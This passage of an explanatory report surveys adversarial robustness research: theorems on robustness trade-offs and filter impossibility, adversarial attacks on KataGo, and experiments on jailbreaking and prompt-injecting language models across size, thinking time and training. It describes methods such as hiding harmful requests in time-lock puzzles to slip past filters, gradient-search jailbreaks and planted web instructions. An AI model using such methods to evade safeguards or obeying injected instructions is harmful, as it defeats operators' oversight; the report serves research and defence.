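Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that one customer in 200 has an AI agent with a flaw that lets a certain attack through every time, and that everyone else's agent is immune. The average success rate is again 0.5%. An attacker who tries 1,000 different customers has about the 99.3% chance of success that the formula gives, but one who tries the same customer 1,000 times has only a 0.5% chance. Smaller differences between targets also make the formula overestimate the chance of success from repeated attempts on one target,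 though by less, as probably happened in the tests of Claude Opus 4.5. The formula also overestimates this chance if the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the attacker's account.

The formula underestimates an attacker's chance of success when the attacker learns from failure. If the first try has a 0.5% chance of success and each failure multiplies that chance by 1.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 58%, compared with 39% if every try had a 0.5% chance. The value of p may also be misleading, because testers often average it over many attacks, including weak ones, whereas a real attacker can drop those and reuse the best.

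### What robustness can cost

If the cat-and-dog classifier is so easy to fool, its developer might look for a better one. Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this can mean giving up some ordinary accuracy. Their model of the data is essentially the example above with one sturdy measurement added. The sturdy measurement points to the right animal with probability q, and the adversary's small changes can't flip it. They showed that a classifier with ordinary error rate e has an accuracy under attack of at most

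e × q / (1 − q).

With q = 0.95, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 1% has an accuracy of at most 19% under attack. A classifier that uses only the sturdy measurement is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

The sturdy measurement is wrong in 5% of ordinary pictures. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of pictures overall must follow the weak measurements on at least four-fifths of that 5%. A typical attacked picture looks exactly the same to the classifier, because the sturdy measurement again points one way and the weak ones the other. The classifier therefore follows the weak measurements again, but this time they are wrong.

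The trade-off exists because no robust evidence is good enough by itself. If the robust measurement were right 99.9% of the time, the formula's limit would exceed 100% and rule out nothing. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether a given real task has the trade-off. People easily recognize slightly altered photographs when they have time to look, which suggests that photographs contain plenty of robust evidence.

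Robustness can also take more data than ordinary accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) studies two classes of examples scattered widely around two opposite centers in d dimensions. With the amount of scatter chosen in the paper, one labeled example is enough to learn a classifier with high ordinary accuracy. Learning a classifier that withstands an adversary's small changes to every coordinate takes a number of examples that grows roughly as √d, so a problem with 100 times as many dimensions needs about 10 times as many examples. This holds for every learning method, however much computing power it uses. In a second model, where each coordinate could only be +1 or −1, robustness required no extra data if the classifier first rounded every coordinate to the nearer of the two values, because the rounding erased the adversary's changes.

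Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a similar result about model size. Suppose a model with m parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions so closely that it has fitted some of the random noise in their labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its output must somewhere change at a rate of at least

√(nd / m)

per unit of change in the input. A model whose output changes steeply is easier to push over a boundary. The standard collection of handwritten digits known as MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. A model with 60,000 parameters may be large enough to fit the labels, but the bound on its steepness is 28. Bringing the bound down to 1 takes about 47 million parameters.

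The theorem assumes noisy labels, parameter values that are not extremely large, and inputs distributed roughly like a bell curve in many dimensions. It shows only that size is necessary for smoothness in a model that fits its data this closely. A large model can still be steep, depending on how it is trained. Mądry and colleagues found in experiments that image networks needed much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images. Whether larger language models are more robust has to be tested experimentally.

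### A reason to expect some help from better averages

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give a more hopeful account. They add random noise to a picture many times and count how often a classifier gets the noisy copies wrong. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each number that makes up the picture, the error rate is μ, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, then the distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

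distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. A small color picture made of 3,072 numbers has typical noisy copies at a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. One error in a hundred among those random copies therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer. An adversary goes straight toward the boundary, while random noise mostly moves the picture sideways.

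Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but the nearest errors that Ford and colleagues could find were at about the predicted distances. They also applied a theorem showing that, for a boundary of any shape, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within the formula's distance of an error. On this view, adversarial examples are unsurprising, and a developer who reduces errors under noise should also push the adversarial ones further away. In their experiments, training on noisy pictures moderately improved resistance to attack, and training against attacks improved accuracy under noise.

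The formula also shows that lowering the error rate under noise increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the distance grows only from 0.23 to 0.31. Doubling the original distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

Training a network to resist one kind of disturbance does not always help with others. A network trained against attacks on MNIST digits became more robust to small changes but no better at handling noise. A similarly trained network for color pictures was 55% accurate on pictures with severely altered contrast, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

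The average in this argument is also taken over noisy pictures, whereas most benchmarks report accuracy on clean ones. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) shows why the difference matters, using an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Ordinary mistakes were mostly on pictures near the true dividing line, which people also found difficult. Adversarial mistakes could occur almost anywhere and were often obvious. Allowing only changes that produced pictures the task could really contain removed 90% of the adversarial mistakes. Training with noise had a similar effect, which supports Ford and colleagues, but a good score on clean pictures would not have predicted where the obvious mistakes were.

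### Prompts that bring out rare behavior

Attacks on language models require a different kind of theorem, because an attacker can write a whole prompt instead of making a small change to an existing one. Wolf and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a weighted mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. A sentence in the prompt that the bad part is more likely to write than the good part increases the bad part's weight, much as evidence shifts a probability under Bayes' rule. They prove that if the bad part has any weight, however small, and stays clearly distinguishable from the rest, then some prompt will make the bad behavior likely.

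Suppose the odds of bad behavior start at one in a million, and each well-chosen sentence from an attacker multiplies them by ten. Six sentences make the odds even, and nine raise the probability to 99.9%. If further training makes the starting odds a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three more sentences to offset it.

This is a good reason to distrust training that makes bad behavior rare without removing it. But the theorem only implies that such a prompt exists. It may be hard to find, or longer than the model accepts. A real model may also not behave like a fixed mixture, for example if it is more likely to treat stranger prompts as attacks.

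### Why a separate filter can fail

If training can't remove the bad behavior, a developer can put a filter in front of the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient filter works. Their main theorem covers filters that check prompts and run significantly faster than the model. They consider this the normal case, since someone would also have to make sure that a filter as powerful as the model was safe.

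The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set amount of computing time, even with many processors. In the best-known design, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. The maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, with r = 2 and n = 55, ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 16. Someone who knows that 55 = 5 × 11 can use the power 24 instead, because 24 is the remainder when 1,024 is divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1). Real puzzles use primes hundreds of digits long.

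In the theorem, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the wording of a harmless-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The attack works for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts.

However, the theorem proves only that there are models for which every fast filter fails. Ball and colleagues admit that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, and ordinary chatbots don't solve number puzzles hidden in the wording of a prompt. They reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that looked like a theoretical edge case until attackers used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't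 show how likely a similar failure is in any particular product.

They also prove versions in which the attack defeats any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for practical computation. In these versions the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key that the attacker uses. The secret-key version assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The public-key version assumes that public-key encryption is possible.

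Another theorem covers filters that check a model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model does. It applies only where harm is hard to recognize, and Ball and colleagues grant that a filter is otherwise trivial to build. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a bank that blocks its agent from paying unfamiliar accounts, because the filter only has to check the account number. Ball and colleagues conclude that nobody can make an AI system safe with external filters alone. The proofs support this as a claim about guarantees for every possible model, but they don't show that filters are of little use on the models people have.

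### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

During much of late 2026, AI systems overturned beliefs about which problems are hard for computers, so theorems that depend on such beliefs need checking. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ball and colleagues do not rely on this hypothesis. As the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm speeds up 3-SAT and its close relatives but not the whole class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is still far slower than polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow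 predicts that it will never beat the 3-SAT solvers already in use.

A proof that P = NP would be far more damaging. Every problem in NP would then have a polynomial-time solution, so one-way functions could not exist and the filter theorems that need them would fail. Whether P = NP was still an open question in early December 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), where Fortnow also says he believes P and NP are different. Even a proof that they differ would not show that one-way functions exist.

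The standard time-lock puzzle fails if someone can quickly factor n into its two primes. RSA encryption also relies on factoring being hard, and AI has made some progress on the problem. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports cheaper attacks on an old key size but says that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Rumors of a polynomial-time factoring method circulated in November, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation as of November 25. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, says the claims that RSA had been broken are false.

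A large quantum computer would break the RSA-based puzzles, so cryptographers have also built puzzles on learning with errors (LWE), a problem about grids of points called lattices. An AI-discovered quantum algorithm has now weakened part of that alternative. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) explains that two structured forms of LWE, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though the algorithm is too slow to use. According to Martin, a panel of cryptographers estimated that an attack on current standards would take far more than 2^1000 operations. The panel found no new attack by conventional computers and no quantum improvement against less structured lattices. Companies run their filters on conventional computers, so Ball and colleagues' assumptions still hold for today's filters.

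The 2026 results matter more for attempts to measure robustness exactly. Ford and colleagues point out that finding the true distance from a picture to a network's nearest error is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. That remains true, but the failure of the exponential time hypothesis removes one argument that the calculation must take exponential time. It doesn't provide a faster method, because the hardness proof translates logic problems into questions about networks, and a faster method would need a translation in the other direction.

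### From theorems to real systems

None of these theorems determines how large the gap is in any real system. The cat-and-dog calculation works because the example specifies exactly how the measurements vary. Nobody has a comparable description of what people type into a chatbot, and nobody knows the weight of the bad part in Wolf and colleagues' mixture for any released model. The formula for repeated attempts needs a value of p, which has to come from tests.

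Mądry and colleagues used the same approach to train one network on handwritten digits and another on small color pictures. Against their strongest attacks, the digit network was more than 89% accurate and the picture network was 46% accurate, and neither figure could have been predicted from the theorems here.

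## Experiments on superhuman Go programs

Failures in programs that play the board game Go are hard to attribute to a lack of capability, because these programs play at a superhuman level. Image networks, by contrast, may fail simply because they are not good enough yet. The same could be true of the game-playing agents targeted in early attacks. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that those agents were simulated humanoids that performed below human level.

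In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board wins. KataGo was the strongest program that anyone could download in 2022. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated that KataGo, even with modest computing per move, was over 600 rating points above the best human. A player with a 600-point lead is expected to win about 97 games in 100.

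The rules also limit an attacker to legal moves, so no input can be dismissed as unfair. The whole aim of training is to resist an opponent. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and in an idealized form this kind of self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues add that Go, unlike the cat-and-dog example, has no fundamental conflict between playing well and resisting attack. For these reasons, high capability should bring worst-case reliability in Go if it does so anywhere.

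### How a bad player beat KataGo

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program then searches ahead from the most promising moves before choosing one. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Above about 128 visits, KataGo plays better than any human.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate.

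The researchers' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search. The researchers then added a rule against early passing and trained a new adversary. The new adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits per move, even with the rule switched off.

The adversary plays Go badly, although the usual rating formula would, from that result, put it about 600 points above KataGo and more than 1,200 above the best human. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it had a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server.

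The adversary wins by exploiting one kind of position. In Go, connected stones of one color form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group that looks hopeless, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. In one game that the team's Go expert analyzed, KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, and someone who had played for only a few months might have seen how.

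Such rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo's training included few of them. David Wu, who created the program, suspects that the network passes information around the ring and counts the same empty points repeatedly. The researchers found some support for a fault of this kind. When they broke a ring by changing the color of one stone, the network's evaluation changed dramatically, although the score changed by at most one point.

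Greater capability had helped KataGo against cruder opponents. Playing without search, an earlier network lost every game to a simple script that made random moves around the edge of the board, while the 2022 network lost 45% of its games as Black. With even four visits of search per move, both networks had little trouble with the script.

### More search, other programs and a human attacker

KataGo lost less often when it searched far more, but it still lost most games. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million visits per move and 72% when it searched ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made a mistake at a million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

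More search helped KataGo more against an earlier version of the adversary, which had less training. In ten positions from games against that version, KataGo had picked a losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The fully trained adversary had trained against much deeper search, and its traps took more moves to complete. In a sample of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in the earlier version's wins. Testing a defense only against current attackers may therefore overstate its strength.

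The adversary also beat programs it had never played before. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better by studying the adversary's games and copying its method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server, then gave the bot nine free stones at the start and won again. A human professional with that lead would beat practically anyone. Finding the weakness took a great deal of computing, but a skilled person can exploit it unaided. Other players have since used the same kind of attack on several top programs.

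Timbers, Bard and colleagues, in *Approximate Exploitability*, got a similar result with replicas of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. They compared two versions, one of which beat the other in about 77% of games. But an adversary trained against the stronger version won about 40% of its games, compared with about 20% for one trained against the weaker version. A developer who chose between the two versions by playing them against each other would have picked the one that was easier to exploit.

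Those percentages underestimated the worst case. When Timbers and colleagues trained the adversary against gradually increasing amounts of search, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang and colleagues interpret the results as a 90% win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with its full 800 visits. They also estimate that AlphaZero with 800 visits played at a level between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman, so the KataGo experiment is stronger evidence about superhuman play.

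### Three attempts at a defense

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from ring positions, many of them picked by hand. By May 2023 this had apparently worked, because the original adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of Wu's defense and two defenses of their own, and new attackers beat all three. In the first of their own, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds, a stepwise version of the min-max problem. In the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from small patches. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design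 might cause the vulnerability.

| Defense | Attack | Attacker's win rate, by the program's visits per move | Attacker's computing, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
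| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The computing shares include the training of any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. The transformer's figure is so high because the program had little training, only enough to reach roughly the level of the top human players. Adapting the original adversary to beat the transformer took less computing than training the transformer did.

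In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take one back, because Go forbids repeating an earlier position. This is strange, since the network's input marks the moves this rule forbids. Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest ring attack to KataGo's practice games. By May 2024, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, but another ring attacker then won 75% of its games.

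The different rings look much alike to a person, and an amateur can counter each one by capturing the small group inside. The programs evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning this general solution.

The defenses did make attacks harder, and each worked well against the attacks it had trained on. But the training made the nine-round program weaker at ordinary play. The undefended KataGo it started from beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits. Over those nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think a developer who could generate varied attacks with less computing might be able to train against enough of them. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while an attacker is probing it.

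### Where matters stand

The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues mention another team's convolutional-transformer hybrid, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

In ordinary play, KataGo remains stronger than any human. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played it in a three-game match in Seoul, receiving two free stones in each game. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points, mainly by protecting his early lead and avoiding fights. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin won the third game by 11.5 points, according to the Korean journalist 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026).

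Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to win a close match, while Pelrine could give a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still win. The two bots ran different versions on different hardware, and Shin's match did not test the ring weakness. Even so, the results clearly show the difference between average and worst-case performance.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond Go. All the programs that lost to ring attacks probably learned by AlphaZero-style training, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this training is at fault, because a program that only plays its equal may never explore certain positions. The experiments did not test programs for poker and the board game Stratego, which use methods designed more directly to produce unexploitable play. The attackers could also practice as much as they wanted against an opponent that never changed,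 which a tournament player can't do but anyone with a downloadable program can. The Go results don't show how often a language model will fail, but they do refute the general claim that enough capability makes a system robust.

### Did KataGo understand Go?

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects even to the word "superhuman", since strong human players can beat the best programs. Chalmers's method of setting aside the disputed word settles most of this, because both sides can agree that KataGo beats the best humans in ordinary games and loses to people who know about the rings.

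Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard that doesn't depend on the word "understanding". A system is "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could never take over a few decisions and reliably get a much better result. KataGo fails this standard because amateurs could save the ring of stones virtually every time.

The argument about understanding is similar. One side can say that KataGo never grasped what it means for a group to be surrounded, which beginners learn early. Tseng and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that leading Go programs "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". The other side can reply that KataGo plays better than everyone who has grasped it. Yet both sides would expect the 2022 KataGo to win an even game against Shin playing normally and to lose to Pelrine using the ring attack.

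Before the weakness was known, a general doubt about KataGo's understanding would not have helped much. Players had used the program since 2019, and to the researchers' knowledge nobody had exploited its trouble with rings. Wang and colleagues didn't know about it either until their adversary found it. Wu's idea about convolutional networks was more useful because it was specific enough to test, even though the transformer's losses counted against it.

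In the spring of 2023, after KataGo had beaten the original adversary in all 400 games, someone who concluded that it now understood rings would have expected it to keep winning. A skeptic who thought it had only learned some examples would have made a better forecast. But those 400 games were a weak test of robustness because they were all against one fixed opponent. Once the retrained adversary had won 47% of its games, both people had the same reason to expect KataGo to lose more.

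## Experiments on whether scale, thinking time and training make language models robust

Go programs stayed exploitable as they grew stronger, but they can only play Go. A language model can read a warning about suspicious instructions and think about whether to follow them, so its robustness might improve along with its other abilities. Adam Gleave, one of the KataGo researchers, took this possibility seriously in a talk called *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024). Gleave noted that more computing and data had solved some problems that more than a decade of research had not. But Gleave worried that dangerous abilities might emerge before robustness, so that the first models capable of large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to simple jailbreaks.

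A developer can make a model larger, let it think longer before it answers, or train it to resist attacks. The first two make the model more capable, so they test whether a more capable model becomes more robust without being trained to resist attacks.

### Size

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked ten sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They turned the models into classifiers for six tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email, so that it was clear whether an attack had worked. They also tested a newer family, Qwen2.5, at up to 14 billion parameters. The attacker could add a short string of text to each message. The strongest attack searched for a separate string for each message using the model's gradients, which show how each change to the text would affect the answer.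 An attack counted only if the model had classified the original message correctly.

Larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the task was to judge which of two words is longer. Refusing harmful requests was the only task on which robustness improved steadily with size, and the Qwen2.5 models in that test had already had safety training.

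Training against attacks worked much better. In each round, the researchers attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered messages to a pool, and trained on a mix of pooled and ordinary messages. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary messages usually held steady or rose, so the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved possible didn't appear.

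Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing that they used more overall. They were also more robust when the attack changed a little. The models had trained on attack strings at the end of a message. When the attacker inserted the string nine-tenths of the way through instead, the large models kept most of their robustness while the small ones lost much of it. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the beginning.

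Howe and colleagues then asked who wins if both sides keep spending. For a model of fixed size, the computing an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time grows roughly as

attack computing = k × (defense computing)^s,

and on the spam task s was below 1 for every model. If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent 100 times as much on training would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. Gleave said in the talk that defense already cost orders of magnitude more than attack. This comparison is a little hard on the developer, who pays for the training once, whereas this attacker has to search again for every message. A universal attack would remove that advantage.

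Encouragingly, k rose with model size. If it keeps rising, attacking a large enough model will take more compute than defending it. But this extrapolates from models with fewer than 12 billion parameters and from attacks that could only add a short string.

A study of image models seems to give size much more credit. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing models and fitted this line:

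attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(number of parameters)

The line gives about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. Larger models are usually trained on more data too, but when the researchers separated the two effects, size still accounted for 12.5 points per tenfold increase and data for only half a point. The line can't hold beyond about 35 billion parameters, where it reaches zero.

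However, none of the attacks adapted to the model, for example by using its answers to choose harder pictures. They included random changes of color and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the picture, standard sets of blurred or noisy images, and artistic renderings of familiar objects. The study therefore measures something closer to ordinary reliability under severe distortion than to worst-case reliability. Ford and colleagues' argument about noise gives some reason to expect worst-case reliability to improve with ordinary reliability, but slowly. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

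One of their side experiments gives better evidence about size. ResNet50, a network with only 26 million parameters, did badly even when the overlaid pattern was faint. After the researchers trained it on pictures with such patterns, it came close to the accuracy of six human volunteers with no added parameters. It learned to handle patterns of new shapes and sizes, but new color schemes still fooled it.

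### What an attack costs

An attack success rate treats every attempt as equal, however much computation it takes. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead counted the arithmetic operations an attacker needs to get half of a set of harmful requests through. They compared three kinds of jailbreak. The first disguises the request using one of eight stock methods picked at random, the second has another language model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the third uses gradients to search for a string to add to the request.

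The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with half a billion. The stock disguises took only 2.8 times as much. Even the twentyfold increase overstates the gain in robustness. The larger model is about 15 times the size, and each step of the gradient search runs it more than a hundred times, so the same number of steps would already have taken about 15 times as much compute. The attacker therefore needed only slightly more steps.

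The success rates within ten steps make the same point, and they also show what different kinds of training did.

| Model | Stock disguises | Rewriting by another model | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 98% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94% | 97% | 73% |
| Tulu 3, after learning from example answers | 50% | 42% | 31% |
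| Tulu 3, after learning people's preferences | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Tulu 3, after practice on checkable problems | 90% | 79% | 54% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86% | 98% | 36% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 83% | 75% | 67% |

Tulu 3 is an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The later stages undid much of the resistance the model had after the first stage. An earlier copy was safer than the finished version against each of the three attacks.

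The extra safety training in the last row used attacks written in ordinary language. It made the model harder to trick with rewritten prompts, but gradient search succeeded almost twice as often as before. Gradient search produces strings unlike anything a person would type, so the training had probably never covered them.

An attacker may be able to use less computation by finding attacks on a small model and reusing them on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found strings that worked on the half-billion-parameter model and tried them on a separate model with 8 billion parameters, where they succeeded 15% of the time. More searching on the small model stopped helping after the first few steps.

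All these models are small by current standards, and another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The attacks were not tailored to any particular model's defenses, and tailored attacks would probably have succeeded more often.

### Thinking time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a developer can let them write more. Writing more makes them better at mathematics and many other tasks, so if it also made them more robust, capability and robustness would improve together. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training either on the attacks.

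In the simplest test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore everything inside a marked block of text. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the right answer plus one. Some attacks filled the block with many examples of wrong answers. In others, a second model made up to 25 attempts, using the failed ones to revise the next. For an attacker with fixed resources, the success rate generally fell toward zero as the model's thinking time increased. Instructions planted on a web page also stopped working in most settings once the model had enough thinking time.

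More thinking didn't help the model resist requests for harmful information. The attacking model kept finding a phrasing that worked within a few attempts, often by turning the request into an innocent-sounding question on the same topic. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the grading than to the model, because an answer to the innocent question may be perfectly acceptable. Their explanation is reasonable, but it also shows a limit of the method, since thinking helps a model apply clear rules and many rules about misuse are unclear.

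People were also more persistent than the automated attacks on arithmetic. Forty human red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking time without knowing which level they faced. They averaged 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. If attempts were independent, the chance of success per attempt would have dropped from about 9% to 4%. Despite this improvement, the red-teamers still collected all 20 successful prompts they wanted at every level.

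Thinking time also gave attackers a new target. One prompt got o1-mini to think less, which made other attacks more effective. But at most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model had thought longest, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated part of the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They varied the thinking allowance from 100 to 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). As the allowance grew, one model, QwQ-32B, went from ignoring about 35% of injected instructions to about 75%. Refusal of harmful requests hardly changed, which agrees with the OpenAI result.

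The benefit can reverse if other people can read the reasoning. A model may mention a secret while it thinks and leave it out of the final answer. The risk builds up over a long chain of reasoning just as it does over repeated attacks. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the answer, one model's resistance to injected instructions dropped from about 90% to below 20% as it was allowed to reason for longer. A leaked password does harm as soon as the attacker sees it, but they caution that an injected command may do no harm until the model acts on it.

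Extra thinking time has helped less against adversarial images. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of them, and the longest thinking time only reduced that to 39%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), which quotes these figures, suggests that extra thinking helps mainly when the model has already had some training on similar attacks. More thinking can do little for a model that has misread the picture. In one example, the picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. A model whose vision the researchers had hardened against attack mentioned the snout 28 times while reasoning. The ordinary version mentioned it four times, concluded that it wasn't there, and gave the wrong answer.

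They tested this on 200 adversarial images. Reasoning step by step raised the accuracy of a heavily hardened model from 62% to 73% and that of a lightly hardened one from 56% to 65.5%. An otherwise similar model without hardening went from 38% to 44.5%. With so few images, the difference between these gains is weak evidence by itself. Two much larger models provide stronger evidence. Reasoning added 10.5 points to the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on clean images but only 5 on attacked ones, where its accuracy reached 18%. A 90-billion-parameter Llama model gained 5 points on clean images and half a point on attacked ones.

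The clearest evidence comes from attacks that could use the model's internals. McDonald and colleagues used a crude method to make the models do more computation, repeating an instruction that contradicted the attacker's goal. With five repetitions, the number of steps the attack needed rose from 25 to 63 on the heavily hardened model, but only from 6 to 7 on the one without hardening. Hardening also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. With step-by-step reasoning, the hardened model was 72.5% accurate and the other 82%. Most of the models were small, and nobody outside the companies can easily harden a leading commercial model to see whether the pattern holds.

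### Training against an automated attacker

Tseng and colleagues thought a Go program might become robust if its developer could efficiently generate enough varied attacks. OpenAI has tried something similar for language models on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. OpenAI then used this model's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

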